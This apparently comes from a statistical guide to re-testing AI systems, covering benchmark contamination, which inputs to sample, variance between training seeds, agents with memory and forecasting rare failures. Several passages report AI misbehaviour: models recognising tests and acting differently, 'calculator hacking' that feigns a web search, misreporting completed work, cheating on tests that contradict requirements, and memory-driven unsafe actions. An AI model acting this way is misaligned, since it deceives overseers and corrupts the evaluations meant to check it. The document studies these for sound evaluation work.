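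An evaluator who matches new billing questions to old ones by difficulty can make the same mistake. If two colleagues rate each candidate question and the evaluator keeps those whose ratings match the old questions, the new set will drift towards the average difficulty of the candidates. The evaluator could detect this drift by having the chosen questions rated again, but not from the original ratings. Human ratings may also be a poor guide to what a model finds hard. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found only a weak relationship between question writers' difficulty labels and how hard the questions were for the 22 models.

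#### Mathematics

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, rebuilt GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Their version, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from a language model. They made several checks that the two sets were equally hard:

- When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
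- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training could not have included GSM8K, did about equally well on both. They served as reference systems.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families showed consistent drops. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests they had partly memorised those problems.

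Annual competitions provide new problems that testers don't have to write themselves. *MathArena* (2025) compared results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school competition. Many models did better on the 2024 edition than expected from their 2025 results, often by 10% to 20%. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) lists the 2026 editions of AIME and two other American competitions among MathArena's current tests.

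A competition can also become harder or easier from year to year. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared three models on problems from before and after their training data ended. All three did better on the older problems overall, but for some competitions the effect was mixed or reversed. Results from a single competition are therefore weak evidence of memorisation.

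#### Recent models

Newer models still score lower when benchmark tasks are modified. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) changed the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. According to Epoch AI, the makers of DeepSWE wrote its tasks from scratch to limit leaks into training data. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Changed requirements may make a task harder, so familiarity with the originals may not explain the whole drop.

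The same paper has more direct evidence about base models, which have not yet had their final training as assistants. After answering one question, some wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K in this way, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8%. ERNIE's GSM8K score falls from 91% to 17% if every reproduced question counts as wrong. The 17% figure is not an estimate of its accuracy on new problems, because it could probably solve many of the reproduced questions without having seen them.

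A lower score on new questions can reveal an error in the first test. If the spring questions had leaked into the assistant's training data, its spring score was too high, and it will score lower on new questions in autumn even though it has not changed.

The best safeguard is to prepare both test sets together. The evaluator collects 400 private questions, shuffles them, uses 200 in spring and keeps the rest locked away until autumn. Because the split is random, the two sets are exchangeable. Recht and colleagues considered this the ideal design but knew of no such held-back set for ImageNet or CIFAR-10. However, the locked questions represent last spring's customers, and customers may ask different questions in autumn.

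### Which population the inputs come from

Generalised accuracy is always measured with respect to a particular population of inputs. For a benchmark, that population is the set of questions the same writers might have produced, which may have little in common with what customers ask. An evaluator can draw new inputs from at least three sources: newly written test questions, real traffic and past incidents.

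#### Newly written questions

Newly written questions come with reference answers, and the evaluator can keep them secret. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on datasets that developers cannot see, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that a model may still know the material behind a newly written question, even if the question is secret. For example, a question may ask a model to use older evidence to predict which gene causes a disease, but the model can recall the answer if its training data include the discovery.

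#### Real traffic and past incidents

A random sample of recent conversations represents actual use much better. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested how well such a sample predicts failures. They took anonymised ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers compared the predicted rates with the rates in real use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

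These are tests of new models, but they allow a direct comparison between two sources of inputs. OpenAI also has a set called Challenging Prompts, made up of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The comparison covered kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Where both methods were available, the random sample predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts, which is little better than chance.

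Prompts are included in a collection of past incidents because an earlier system failed on them. The collection therefore provides little information about failures that only the current system has, or about how often customers send such prompts. These prompts are the right inputs for confirming a repair, but the failure rate on them does not estimate the failure rate in ordinary use.

Testing on real traffic has limits too. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted rates no better overall than assuming they would stay the same as for the previous model. Their method did better mainly where rates changed a lot. The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They trace most of this error to differences between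 the test set-up and the live service, which realistic inputs can't correct. With a perfect copy of the live set-up, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The sample also excluded business customers, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, and conversations with attached files. If the billing company's sample leaves out every conversation with an attached invoice, the pass rate applies only to conversations without one.

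Traffic also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although OpenAI also changed the system instructions during these periods. A pass mark that ignores differences between weeks may therefore be too strict. The billing company can check this by splitting its spring results by week. If the weekly pass rates vary more than chance allows, the pass mark needs to allow for that variation, and both tests should cover several weeks.

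A single customer also often asks several related questions. Suppose 50 customers supply four questions each, and the intraclass correlation within a customer is 0.3. The formula for pooled runs applies, with customers in place of inputs, and gives a standard error √(1 + 3 × 0.3) ≈ 1.4 times that of 200 unrelated questions. Sampling one question per customer avoids this increase.

#### Public conversations as a substitute

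Outside evaluators rarely have access to a company's traffic. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a substitute, WildChat, which is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI models wrote new final replies to about 100,000 of the conversations. The predicted failure rates were wrong by a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly good for conversations two to three years old. But errors were about 37 times larger for the failures most closely tied to agents, such as misrepresenting what work the model had completed. WildChat consists mostly of short chats and contains little agentic work.

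In the main study by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic and 2.44 with public conversations from WildChat. Public conversations are therefore a reasonable source for re-testing a chatbot when nothing better is available, but a poor one for an agent.

### When a system recognises a test

New test inputs can represent untested ones only if whether an input is in the test is unrelated to how the system responds to it. A system that recognises tests and behaves differently during them breaks this condition. Adding more questions to the test doesn't help, because the system can behave differently on those too.

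Suppose the billing assistant fails on 1% of the questions it takes to be tests and 3% of the rest. It recognises 99% of test questions and mistakes 5% of real questions for tests. The measured failure rate will be 1.02%, while customers experience 2.9%. A re-test on new questions of the same style will also give about 1.02%, so the two tests will agree even though both understate the failure rate customers experience.

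The recognition rates in this example are close to measured ones. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour as evaluation or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, and 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Private tests were as easy to recognise as public ones, so keeping questions secret doesn't solve this problem.

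The failure rates in the example are invented. A model that can recognise a test will not necessarily act on that recognition. Without being prompted, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how others were overseeing or grading it in 0.84% to 76% of test records, depending on the type of test, and in 0.12% of real conversations. OpenAI states on its alignment blog that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some tests of model behaviour.

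Tests that start from real conversations reduce the problem considerably. Williams and colleagues used three measures, including the two above, and all three were within a factor of 2.6 of their real-use values in the simulated deployments.

A test can be representative even if the system recognizes it as a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between tasks that look like tests and environments that do. If a customer asks the billing assistant how to claim a refund for something they never bought, the assistant may suspect a test. But if real customers make this request as often as it appears in the test, the suspicion arises equally often in service, and the results still carry over. An account with a made-up name and no payment history can make the test unrepresentative, because the assistant would see such an account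 only in a test. To separate the two effects, the institute collected records of its own staff using the coding agent Claude Code for real work.

Agents are the hardest case because their tools must also seem real. An evaluator can't let an agent under test issue real refunds, so another model has to imitate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff using the coding agent Codex. They asked a GPT-5.4 model to pick the real record from pairs of one real and one simulated. With a basic simulator, it chose the simulated record 11.6% of the time. Giving the simulator the original record, a copy of the code from the same date, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services raised this to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

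The billing company could run a similar check by mixing its new test conversations with real ones and asking a capable model to identify the tests. If the model can do so reliably, the company should fix whatever makes the tests recognizable before comparing scores. If it can't, a more capable system might still notice a difference, so the company should repeat the check with newer models.

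## Testing new instances from the same training process

If the vendor of the billing assistant trained its model again with the same data and settings, the second model would be a new instance with somewhat different strengths and faults, because several steps in training involve chance. A new-instance re-test measures these differences to show how much of a test result is due to the training process and how much is specific to the instance that the evaluator tested.

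*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) calls a trained model an *artifact* and the process that produces it a *procedure*. The procedure includes the model's architecture, its training data and the method for choosing its starting weights. "This assistant refuses 95% of improper refund requests" is a claim about an artifact, and tests of that assistant can support it. "Our training method produces assistants that refuse 95% of improper refund requests" is a claim about a procedure, so testing one assistant provides a sample of only one.

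### Underspecification

Much of the current interest in this problem goes back to *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020). They call a training process *underspecified* if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Because these models score about the same, chance determines which one the developer gets, yet they may behave very differently on other kinds of input.

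D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their training seed. On ordinary test photographs, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

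Some failures in deployment have causes other than underspecification. If a misleading shortcut, such as relying on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious moles, improves predictions on the training data, every good model will learn it, so testing a single instance can reveal a fault of the whole process. With underspecification, the faults differ between instances, so testing one can miss faults in another.

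### Suites of models that differ only by seed

To study this variation in language models, researchers have trained the same model many times. Sellam and colleagues released 25 versions of BERT, an early language model, with different starting weights and data orders. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) used ten models with seven billion parameters each that differed only in the seed for their starting weights.

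Van der Wal and colleagues found that average accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, but two of the ten runs at the largest size had accuracy more than two standard deviations from the mean on some tasks. These were also the only runs with sudden spikes in training error, so a vendor's training records may help identify an unusual instance.

Models with different seeds had similar average scores but disagreed a good deal on individual questions. On two sets of science questions, the agreement between their answers was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An old instance's results are therefore a better guide to how often the next instance will fail than to which questions it will fail.

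### The study of 150 models

None of these suites included models trained to refuse dangerous requests. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, October 2026) reports what happens to refusals when a developer repeats all of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Pretraining produces a base model, which *post-training* then turns into an assistant.

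Chang and colleagues started from 75 public base models with one billion parameters each, made from 25 *data recipes* with three pretraining seeds per recipe. A data recipe is a pretraining collection with its own sources, filters and mixtures. The researchers gave every base model the same safety training twice, using two post-training seeds that changed only the order of the training examples. This produced 150 models.

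Each model answered each of 3,212 adversarial prompts 20 times, and another model judged whether each answer was a refusal. The researchers calculated every model's non-refusal rate on each prompt, then correlated these rates between pairs of models. They corrected the correlations for sampling noise, because with only 20 answers per prompt, even identical models would not correlate perfectly.

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
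|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.984 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Repeating the post-training of one base model hardly changed which prompts the resulting model failed on. Repeating the pretraining changed this a lot, and also changing the data made only a little further difference. The order of these three effects, from smallest to largest, was the same in all 25 recipes.

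If the influences are additive, the correlations can be read as shares of variance. About 78% of the variation between prompts is common to all the models, because some prompts are harder than others for every model to refuse. The data recipe accounts for 3% (0.811 − 0.779), the pretraining run for 17% and the post-training seed for 2%.

The average non-refusal rate depends on the same influences in different proportions:

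| Source of variation | Which prompts a model fails on | How often it fails on average |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all models | 78% | Not applicable |
| Data recipe | 3% | 49% |
| Pretraining run | 17% | 32% |
| Post-training seed | 2% | 19% |

The training process therefore seems to determine how often a model fails much more than which prompts it fails on. However, the split in the last column is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the data recipe's share.

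#### Repeating a run with its own seed

A training seed does not fully determine the result. Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more with its original seed, starting weights and data order, then gave the copies the same safety training. Across the original and the two reruns, models from different runs had an average correlation of 0.844. The comparable figures for that recipe were 0.985 for models from the same pretraining run and 0.814 for models from runs with different seeds.

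The reruns were almost as different from the original as runs with new seeds, probably because of the rounding described earlier. In a short trial, the weights of same-seed runs already differed after the first training step. If a vendor retrains a model with the same seed, the evaluator should therefore treat the result as a new instance.

The pattern of refusals can also help an evaluator tell whether the vendor repeated pretraining or only post-training. Chang and colleagues matched each of 75 models to the one with the most similar pattern among 75 candidates, one from each pretraining run. They identified the right run every time using nearly all the prompts, and 98% of the time using a random 50. If a vendor repeated only the post-training, this pattern would stay largely intact. Chang and colleagues tested only one post-training method, so the matching may not work after other kinds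 of fine-tuning.

#### Comparing recipes with one model each

A developer who wants to know which of two data recipes produces safer models might train one model from each and compare their average non-refusal rates. Chang and colleagues found that, in 23.4% of comparisons, this ranked the recipes in the opposite order from the averages of all six models per recipe.

Using a single model's result to estimate its recipe's average gives a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. The recipes' averages have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the error is about as large as the differences the developer is trying to measure. Averaging the results from three base models, each with one post-training seed, reduces the standard error to 1.99 points.

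Running extra post-training seeds on one base model takes less compute than repeating pretraining, but it reduces the error less. If pretraining and post-training contribute to the error in a ratio of 32 to 19, even unlimited post-training seeds would leave a standard error of about 2.7 points.

#### Limits of size and family

All the models have at most one billion parameters, far fewer than current frontier models. The correlation was 0.17 lower for models that shared only a recipe than for models that shared a pretraining run. For one recipe, the researchers also measured this difference in smaller models, and found 0.20 at 150 million parameters and 0.21 at 300 million. Three sizes are too few to predict the difference in models hundreds of times larger. Chang and colleagues report that each of the ten seven-billion-parameter runs mentioned above took about 15,000 hours on an A100 processor,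 which explains why such studies stay small.

The models also come from one family and one post-training method. For one recipe, replacing the safety data with another public collection made almost no difference to the fall. The judge is a bigger weakness because it missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, but a check against human labels lowered that to 28%. The absolute rates are unreliable, but human labels for four of the models confirmed that models from one pretraining run agree more with each other.

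Chang and colleagues note that in earlier BERT suites, a new fine-tuning seed changed a model's answers more than a new pretraining seed did, so pretraining is not always the main source of disagreement. An estimate taken from similar systems should therefore be for the same kind of score.

### The between-instance term

The earlier formulas for the variance of a score covered inputs and runs. A new-instance re-test needs two further quantities. V_inst is the variance of the true pass rate between instances, and r is the correlation between two instances' pass probabilities across inputs. With n inputs and K runs per input, each test contributes the following to the variance of the difference between two scores:

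new instance, new inputs: V_inst + (V_in + V_out/K)/n

new instance, repeated inputs: V_inst + ((1 − r) × V_in + V_out/K)/n

On repeated inputs, the differences in difficulty no longer cancel completely, because two instances find somewhat different questions hard.

The earlier assistant has an input variance of 0.15 and an output variance of 0.05, and each test uses 100 inputs with five runs each. As an illustration, we can use the 3.44 points and the correlation of 0.811 from the 150 models for this assistant. V_inst is then 0.0344², or about 0.0012.

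| Re-test | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance of a fall of 4 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| Same instance, repeated inputs | 1.4 points | 0.2% |
| Same instance, new inputs | 5.7 points | 24% |
| New instance, repeated inputs | 5.6 points | 24% |
| New instance, new inputs | 7.5 points | 30% |

Keeping the old questions helps much less once the vendor has retrained the model. If the vendor repeated only the post-training, the standard deviation on repeated inputs would be about 3.4 points. It is therefore worth asking which stage the vendor repeated.

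Asking more questions doesn't reduce V_inst, so with one instance in each test, the standard deviation of the difference stays above √2 × 3.44 = 4.9 points. Averaging over m instances in the first test changes the instance term in the variance from 2 × V_inst to (1 + 1/m) × V_inst, which lowers this minimum towards 3.4 points as m grows.

The borrowed figure is only a stand-in. It comes from models that failed to refuse a large share of hard prompts, and an assistant that fails 1% of the time can't vary by several points as they did. The evaluator should measure V_inst directly if there are enough instances. Assuming a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 6 times the measured value with three instances, and from 0.8 to 1.4 times with 25.

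For the uncertainty in a process's average score, Sellam and colleagues offer the *Multi-Bootstrap*, which works as follows:

1. Draw as many instances as there are in the data, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw the test inputs in the same way.
3. Calculate the average score of the drawn instances on the drawn inputs.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The standard deviation of the averages estimates the standard error.

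The method makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions, but it needs a reasonable number of instances. With only three, the resampling understates the variance between instances by about a third.

### How little one instance says about the process

Often the question is whether a process ever produces an unacceptable instance. Call an instance bad if its failure rate exceeds the limit that the operator has set. If a share s of all instances are bad, the probability that m randomly drawn instances are all good is (1 − s)^m. The 95% upper bound on s is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

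s = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

| Instances tested, all good | 95% upper bound on the share of bad instances |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |

One good instance is therefore compatible with a process that produces a bad one 19 times out of 20. Two of the ten largest models in the study by van der Wal and colleagues had unusual runs. Someone who tested one of the ten at random would have missed both unusual runs 80% of the time, and testing three at random would have missed both 47% of the time.

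The bound also assumes that the test detects every bad instance. If it detects only half of them, 59 passes give an upper bound of about 10% instead of 5%.

An evaluator can draw a tighter conclusion from the measured failure rates than from labelling each instance good or bad. If three instances have failure rates of 1.0%, 1.1% and 1.2%, then under a hierarchical model with a normal or Beta population distribution, another instance would be unlikely to have a rate of 5%. But this conclusion again depends on the assumed distribution, because three similar instances can't rule out a separate group of unusual ones.

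Training 59 instances is not feasible for large models. Pretraining a seven-billion-parameter model 59 times, at 15,000 processor hours per run, would take 885,000 processor hours.

### If the developer deploys only one model

A frontier developer might object that testing new instances from the same training process is irrelevant because it trains and deploys only one large model. Its customers will never use the models that other seeds would have produced.

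The objection is correct for claims about the deployed model. If the billing assistant's weights and set-up have not changed, its pass mark should not include V_inst. Variation between hypothetical instances also doesn't affect this assistant's users, because they all use the same instance and face the same faults.

But developers and researchers make many claims about the training process. A developer may say a new method of safety training works, or plan to use it for the next model. A customer may want to know what will happen when they fine-tune a base model on their own data. All of these cases concern instances that nobody has tested yet.

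*Why2Speak* (2026) shows why such claims need caution. It compares two reward objectives for reinforcement learning, with three seeds each, and measures how strongly the resulting models' behaviour depends on their reasoning. For one objective, the effects were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each statistically significant against that run's own controls. A researcher who ran only the first or third seed would have concluded that the objective increases this dependence, when the second seed showed a decrease. For the other objective, the effects were +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The variation between runs was larger than the difference between the objectives.

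Single runs are still common because compute is expensive. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets to study how narrow training can cause broader misbehaviour. It used one seed for each of the 104 combinations and acknowledges that its uncertainty estimates leave out most of the variation between fine-tuning runs. Its overall patterns are based on many combinations, but a small difference between two combinations could easily be due to the choice of seeds.

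Large effects are more likely to reappear when a model is retrained with a new seed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) describes three-billion-parameter models trained with three seeds per approach. Large gains on two language benchmarks appeared with every seed, while a small effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. A developer who can do only one training run should therefore limit claims about the training process to effects much larger than the variation measured in similar models.

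### Whether a successor counts as a new draw

When a vendor replaces its model with a new version, the old test results are useful only to the extent that the two versions are exchangeable. They are exchangeable if the vendor only repeated the training process with a new seed. Usually, though, the vendor has changed the data, the model's size or the training methods, often to correct faults that users found in the previous version. Testers who know which version is newer then have reason to expect different results from it.

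*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the predecessor's results would have been misleading. The researchers used a programming benchmark whose tests contradict the written requirements, so a model can pass only by cheating. Without memory, four Claude models cheated at rates between 28% and 30%. The researchers then gave each model notes it had written during ten earlier sessions, in which changing an outdated test was correct.

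| Model | Increase in cheating with its own notes |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 19 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 45 points |

Opus 4.8 cheated in 74% of cases with notes, but an evaluator who had tested it and Opus 4.7 only without notes might have concluded that the two were interchangeable. The increase with notes was larger for the newer model in both families, which suggests a trend rather than random variation between instances. But the trend doesn't extend to Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, whose rate rose only from 18% to 19%.

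A predecessor can still be a useful guide. In the OpenAI study described earlier, the previous model's rates of misbehavior predicted GPT-5.4's rates about as well as the simulated deployment did. But nobody knows beforehand which rates will stay the same.

If a vendor has released many versions, the evaluator may be able to treat the changes between versions as exchangeable, even though the versions themselves are not. Suppose the billing assistant has had ten updates, and each changed its pass rate by between −3 and +5 points. These changes give a rough range for the effect of the next update, but only if that update resembles the earlier ones. A move to a new base model probably doesn't, so the evaluator should treat the first test after such a move as a first test rather than a re-test.

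### Fine-tunes as cheap new instances

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so evaluators can train many instances. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on two ordinary instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination. They left out training examples about safety, then measured how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled.

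Every combination fulfilled clearly more unsafe requests after fine-tuning than before, so the increase is a result of the training process. Its size depended partly on the seed. In the most extreme case, models that differed only in their seed fulfilled from 73% to 82% of the requests. Some of that gap comes from random sampling of the answers, but the results also varied between seeds at temperature zero.

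*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar experience. Its researchers had been comparing training recipes by the scores of single runs. When they repeated one recipe and changed only the seeds, the variance from training was about twice the sampling variance that people usually report. If the two variances add, the correct standard error is about 1.7 (√3) times the usual one.

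Average scores don't show all of the variation between instances. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) points out that most research on seeds looks at overall scores and overlooks how results on individual test items change. Two fine-tuned billing assistants with the same pass rate may give bad answers to different customers, so a list of one assistant's known problems is not a safe guide to the other's.

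Different customers' fine-tunes form a wider population. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 public models derived from four small open base models. Some handle programming tasks, others act as safety filters, and some have had their refusals removed on purpose. A tester could use a random sample to estimate the share of these derivatives that are unsafe. That estimate would provide little information about the billing company's fine-tune, which is better compared with other customer-service models.

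Repeating the fine-tuning also leaves the base model fixed. A developer could test 59 fine-tunes of one base model, find all of them acceptable, and conclude that at most 5% of such fine-tunes are bad. That conclusion would not extend to fine-tunes of the next base model, because all 59 share whatever was particular to one pretraining run.

### Agents with their own memory

New instances are even easier to create for agents that keep notes, because they need only a new memory, not more training. If each employee at the billing company has an assistant with its own memory, the company runs one instance per employee, all with the same weights.

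Instances of the same model can behave very differently. Liang and colleagues had models do minor clean-up tasks for users who told them to stop asking for confirmation. The models wrote notes about this, and the researchers gave the notes to fresh sessions with high-stakes tasks, such as changing payment details. Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in under 1% of cases without notes and in 66% to 81% with them, depending on the type of task. A test with an empty memory would therefore have missed nearly all of the unsafe behavior of an agent that had these notes.

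The researchers collected up to 120 notes per model by combining 20 clean-up tasks with six ways of objecting to confirmation requests. An evaluator can use the same design to sample a population of memories. However, all these sessions encouraged the same habit, so the results do not measure how often ordinary use produces such notes.

An agent's memory also grows, so a new agent is a poor match for an old one. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues measured the effect of this growth separately from changes in the agent's work, which is necessary because the work itself may become riskier. When they ran an email assistant on a real mailbox from the energy company Enron, violations accumulated both with and without memory, as the company neared collapse and the emails became more sensitive.

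Their method has three steps:

1. Build a memory from the first 200 interactions, then from the first 400, and so on, and save a copy each time.
2. Give the agent the same 40 test requests with each saved memory, without letting it store anything new.
3. Run the same requests with no memory, and count only the violations that the memory caused.

Violations increased as the memory grew for most of the eight memory designs. Designs that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of about 30% to 50% on two invented office scenarios. A design that used only recent material usually stayed between 10% and 20%. These rates come from requests chosen because they had caused trouble in a pilot, so they overstate the risk in ordinary use. A random set of requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

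Al-Tawaha and colleagues also shuffled the order of the interactions, and the upward trend mostly remained. The amount and content of the memory therefore seem to matter more than its order, though complete shuffling substantially reduced the violations in one design that arranges memories in a tree. With most designs, then, two agents that have seen similar material in a different order are roughly exchangeable, unless their ages are very different.

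An agent can become unsafe suddenly. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes an agent whose safety remained stable as its memory grew, then collapsed at round 60. An evaluator who stopped at round 50 would have seen no sign of the collapse.

The billing company should therefore sample memories from assistants of every age in use and give each assistant the same questions. It should test saved copies so that the test doesn't alter the original memories. If 59 randomly chosen assistants are all acceptable, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its assistants are bad. This result applies to assistants with the current model and range of memories, so the company needs a new sample once the memories grow beyond that range.

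## What each re-test says about deployment risk

One instance usually serves every user of a deployed assistant. If the billing assistant mishandles refunds for closed accounts, it does so for every customer who has closed an account. Differences between instances would average out if each customer had a different one, but here all customers are exposed to whatever faults the one instance happens to have.

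### A million queries to one instance

Failure rates in the earlier population of instances follow Beta(2, 98), with a mean of 2%. If customers send a million queries, the expected number of failures is 20,000 whether one instance answers every query or a different instance answers each. The spread around 20,000 is much wider when one instance answers every query.

If every query went to a fresh instance, each would fail independently with probability 2%. The variance of the total number of failures would be 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 19,600, so the standard deviation would be 140.

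If one instance gives all million answers, they share a single randomly drawn failure rate. The beta-binomial formula multiplies the variance by (100 + 1,000,000)/101, or about 9,900, which raises the standard deviation to about 13,900.

| | A fresh instance for each query | One instance for all queries |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Standard deviation | 140 | 13,900 |
| Middle 90% of outcomes | 19,770 to 20,230 | 3,600 to 47,000 |
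| Chance of more than 40,000 failures | Practically zero | 9% |

More traffic doesn't reduce this uncertainty if every query goes to the same instance. With ten million queries, the standard deviation would stay at 70% of the expected total, whereas it would fall from 0.7% to 0.2% if each query went to a fresh instance.

The first column assumes a fresh instance for each query, which no real service uses. But a planner makes the same calculation by multiplying an average failure rate by the number of queries and adding a small margin for chance.

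### What a clean test still allows

Suppose the billing company tests its assistant 3,000 times and sees no failures. If the runs are independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p comes from the same calculation as the earlier bound on the share of bad instances, with n runs in place of m instances:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 runs, the bound is 0.1%, which still allows 1,000 failures in a million queries. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. It also warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nobody has yet seen it fail.

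Under the new-input scheme, the bound applies to one instance's average failure rate over a population of inputs, and each of the 3,000 runs needs its own input, drawn independently from that population. Running one question 3,000 times gives a bound for that question only. Running 300 questions ten times each is an intermediate case. If the assistant always passes or always fails a given question, the repeat runs add no information and the bound is 3/300, or 1%.

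Several things can void the bound or weaken it:

- The instance changes. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on one set of rule-based questions rose from 89.7% in March to 98.5% in April, under the same model name and with no announced update. The paper attributes this to a silent change, although run-to-run chance may have contributed. A bound from March would not cover a system that changed in April, even if the change was an improvement.
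- The scorer misses failures. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 0.2%.
- Someone repeats the test until it comes out clean. With a true failure rate of 0.1%, a single test of 3,000 runs is clean 5% of the time, but at least one of ten such tests is clean 40% of the time.
- The test inputs don't resemble the real ones, or the system recognises them as a test.

The bound is also a poor forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, compare the rule of three with Bayesian estimates. They recommend putting all the available information into the prior, and warn that an upper bound chosen out of caution can backfire in later calculations. "It is better to be candid than conservative", they write. For an AI system, the available information includes how other instances from the same process have performed. Here is what a clean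 test of 3,000 runs implies under three priors:

| Prior for the failure rate | Expected failures in a million queries | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1): all rates equally likely | 330 | 0.10% |
| Beta(2, 98): mean 2% | 650 | 0.15% |
| Beta(1, 9,999): mean 0.01% | 77 | 0.02% |

The rule of three is too optimistic for the second population, because fewer than one instance in 200 has a failure rate below 0.1%. Even after the clean test, there is an 18% chance that this instance's rate is above 0.1%. For the third population, the rule is much too pessimistic.

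### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A count of zero failures contains no information about near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more from the same inputs by measuring how close each one comes to causing a failure. Their method has five steps:

1. For each test query, estimate its *elicitation probability* p, the probability that a sampled output shows the unwanted behaviour.
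2. Convert p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, estimate S, the share of all queries that would score higher.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, through the ten points.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n. The result, ψ = −(log n + b)/a, is the score that one query in n should exceed. Convert it back into a probability, Q(n).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The largest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns. In one, the Gumbel pattern, log S falls in a nearly straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues argue informally for expecting this pattern, but its main support is that the forecasts often work.

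Suppose the line for a 1,000-query test puts the elicitation probability at 0.01% for the top query in 100 and at 0.1% for the top query in 1,000. Between these two points, −log p shrinks by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Because the line is straight, −log p shrinks by the same fraction with every further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is 0.56% for the top query in 10,000, 2.1% for the top query in 100,000 and 5.4% for the top query in a million.

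From these top quantiles, Jones and colleagues forecast three measures of risk:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries in deployment.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
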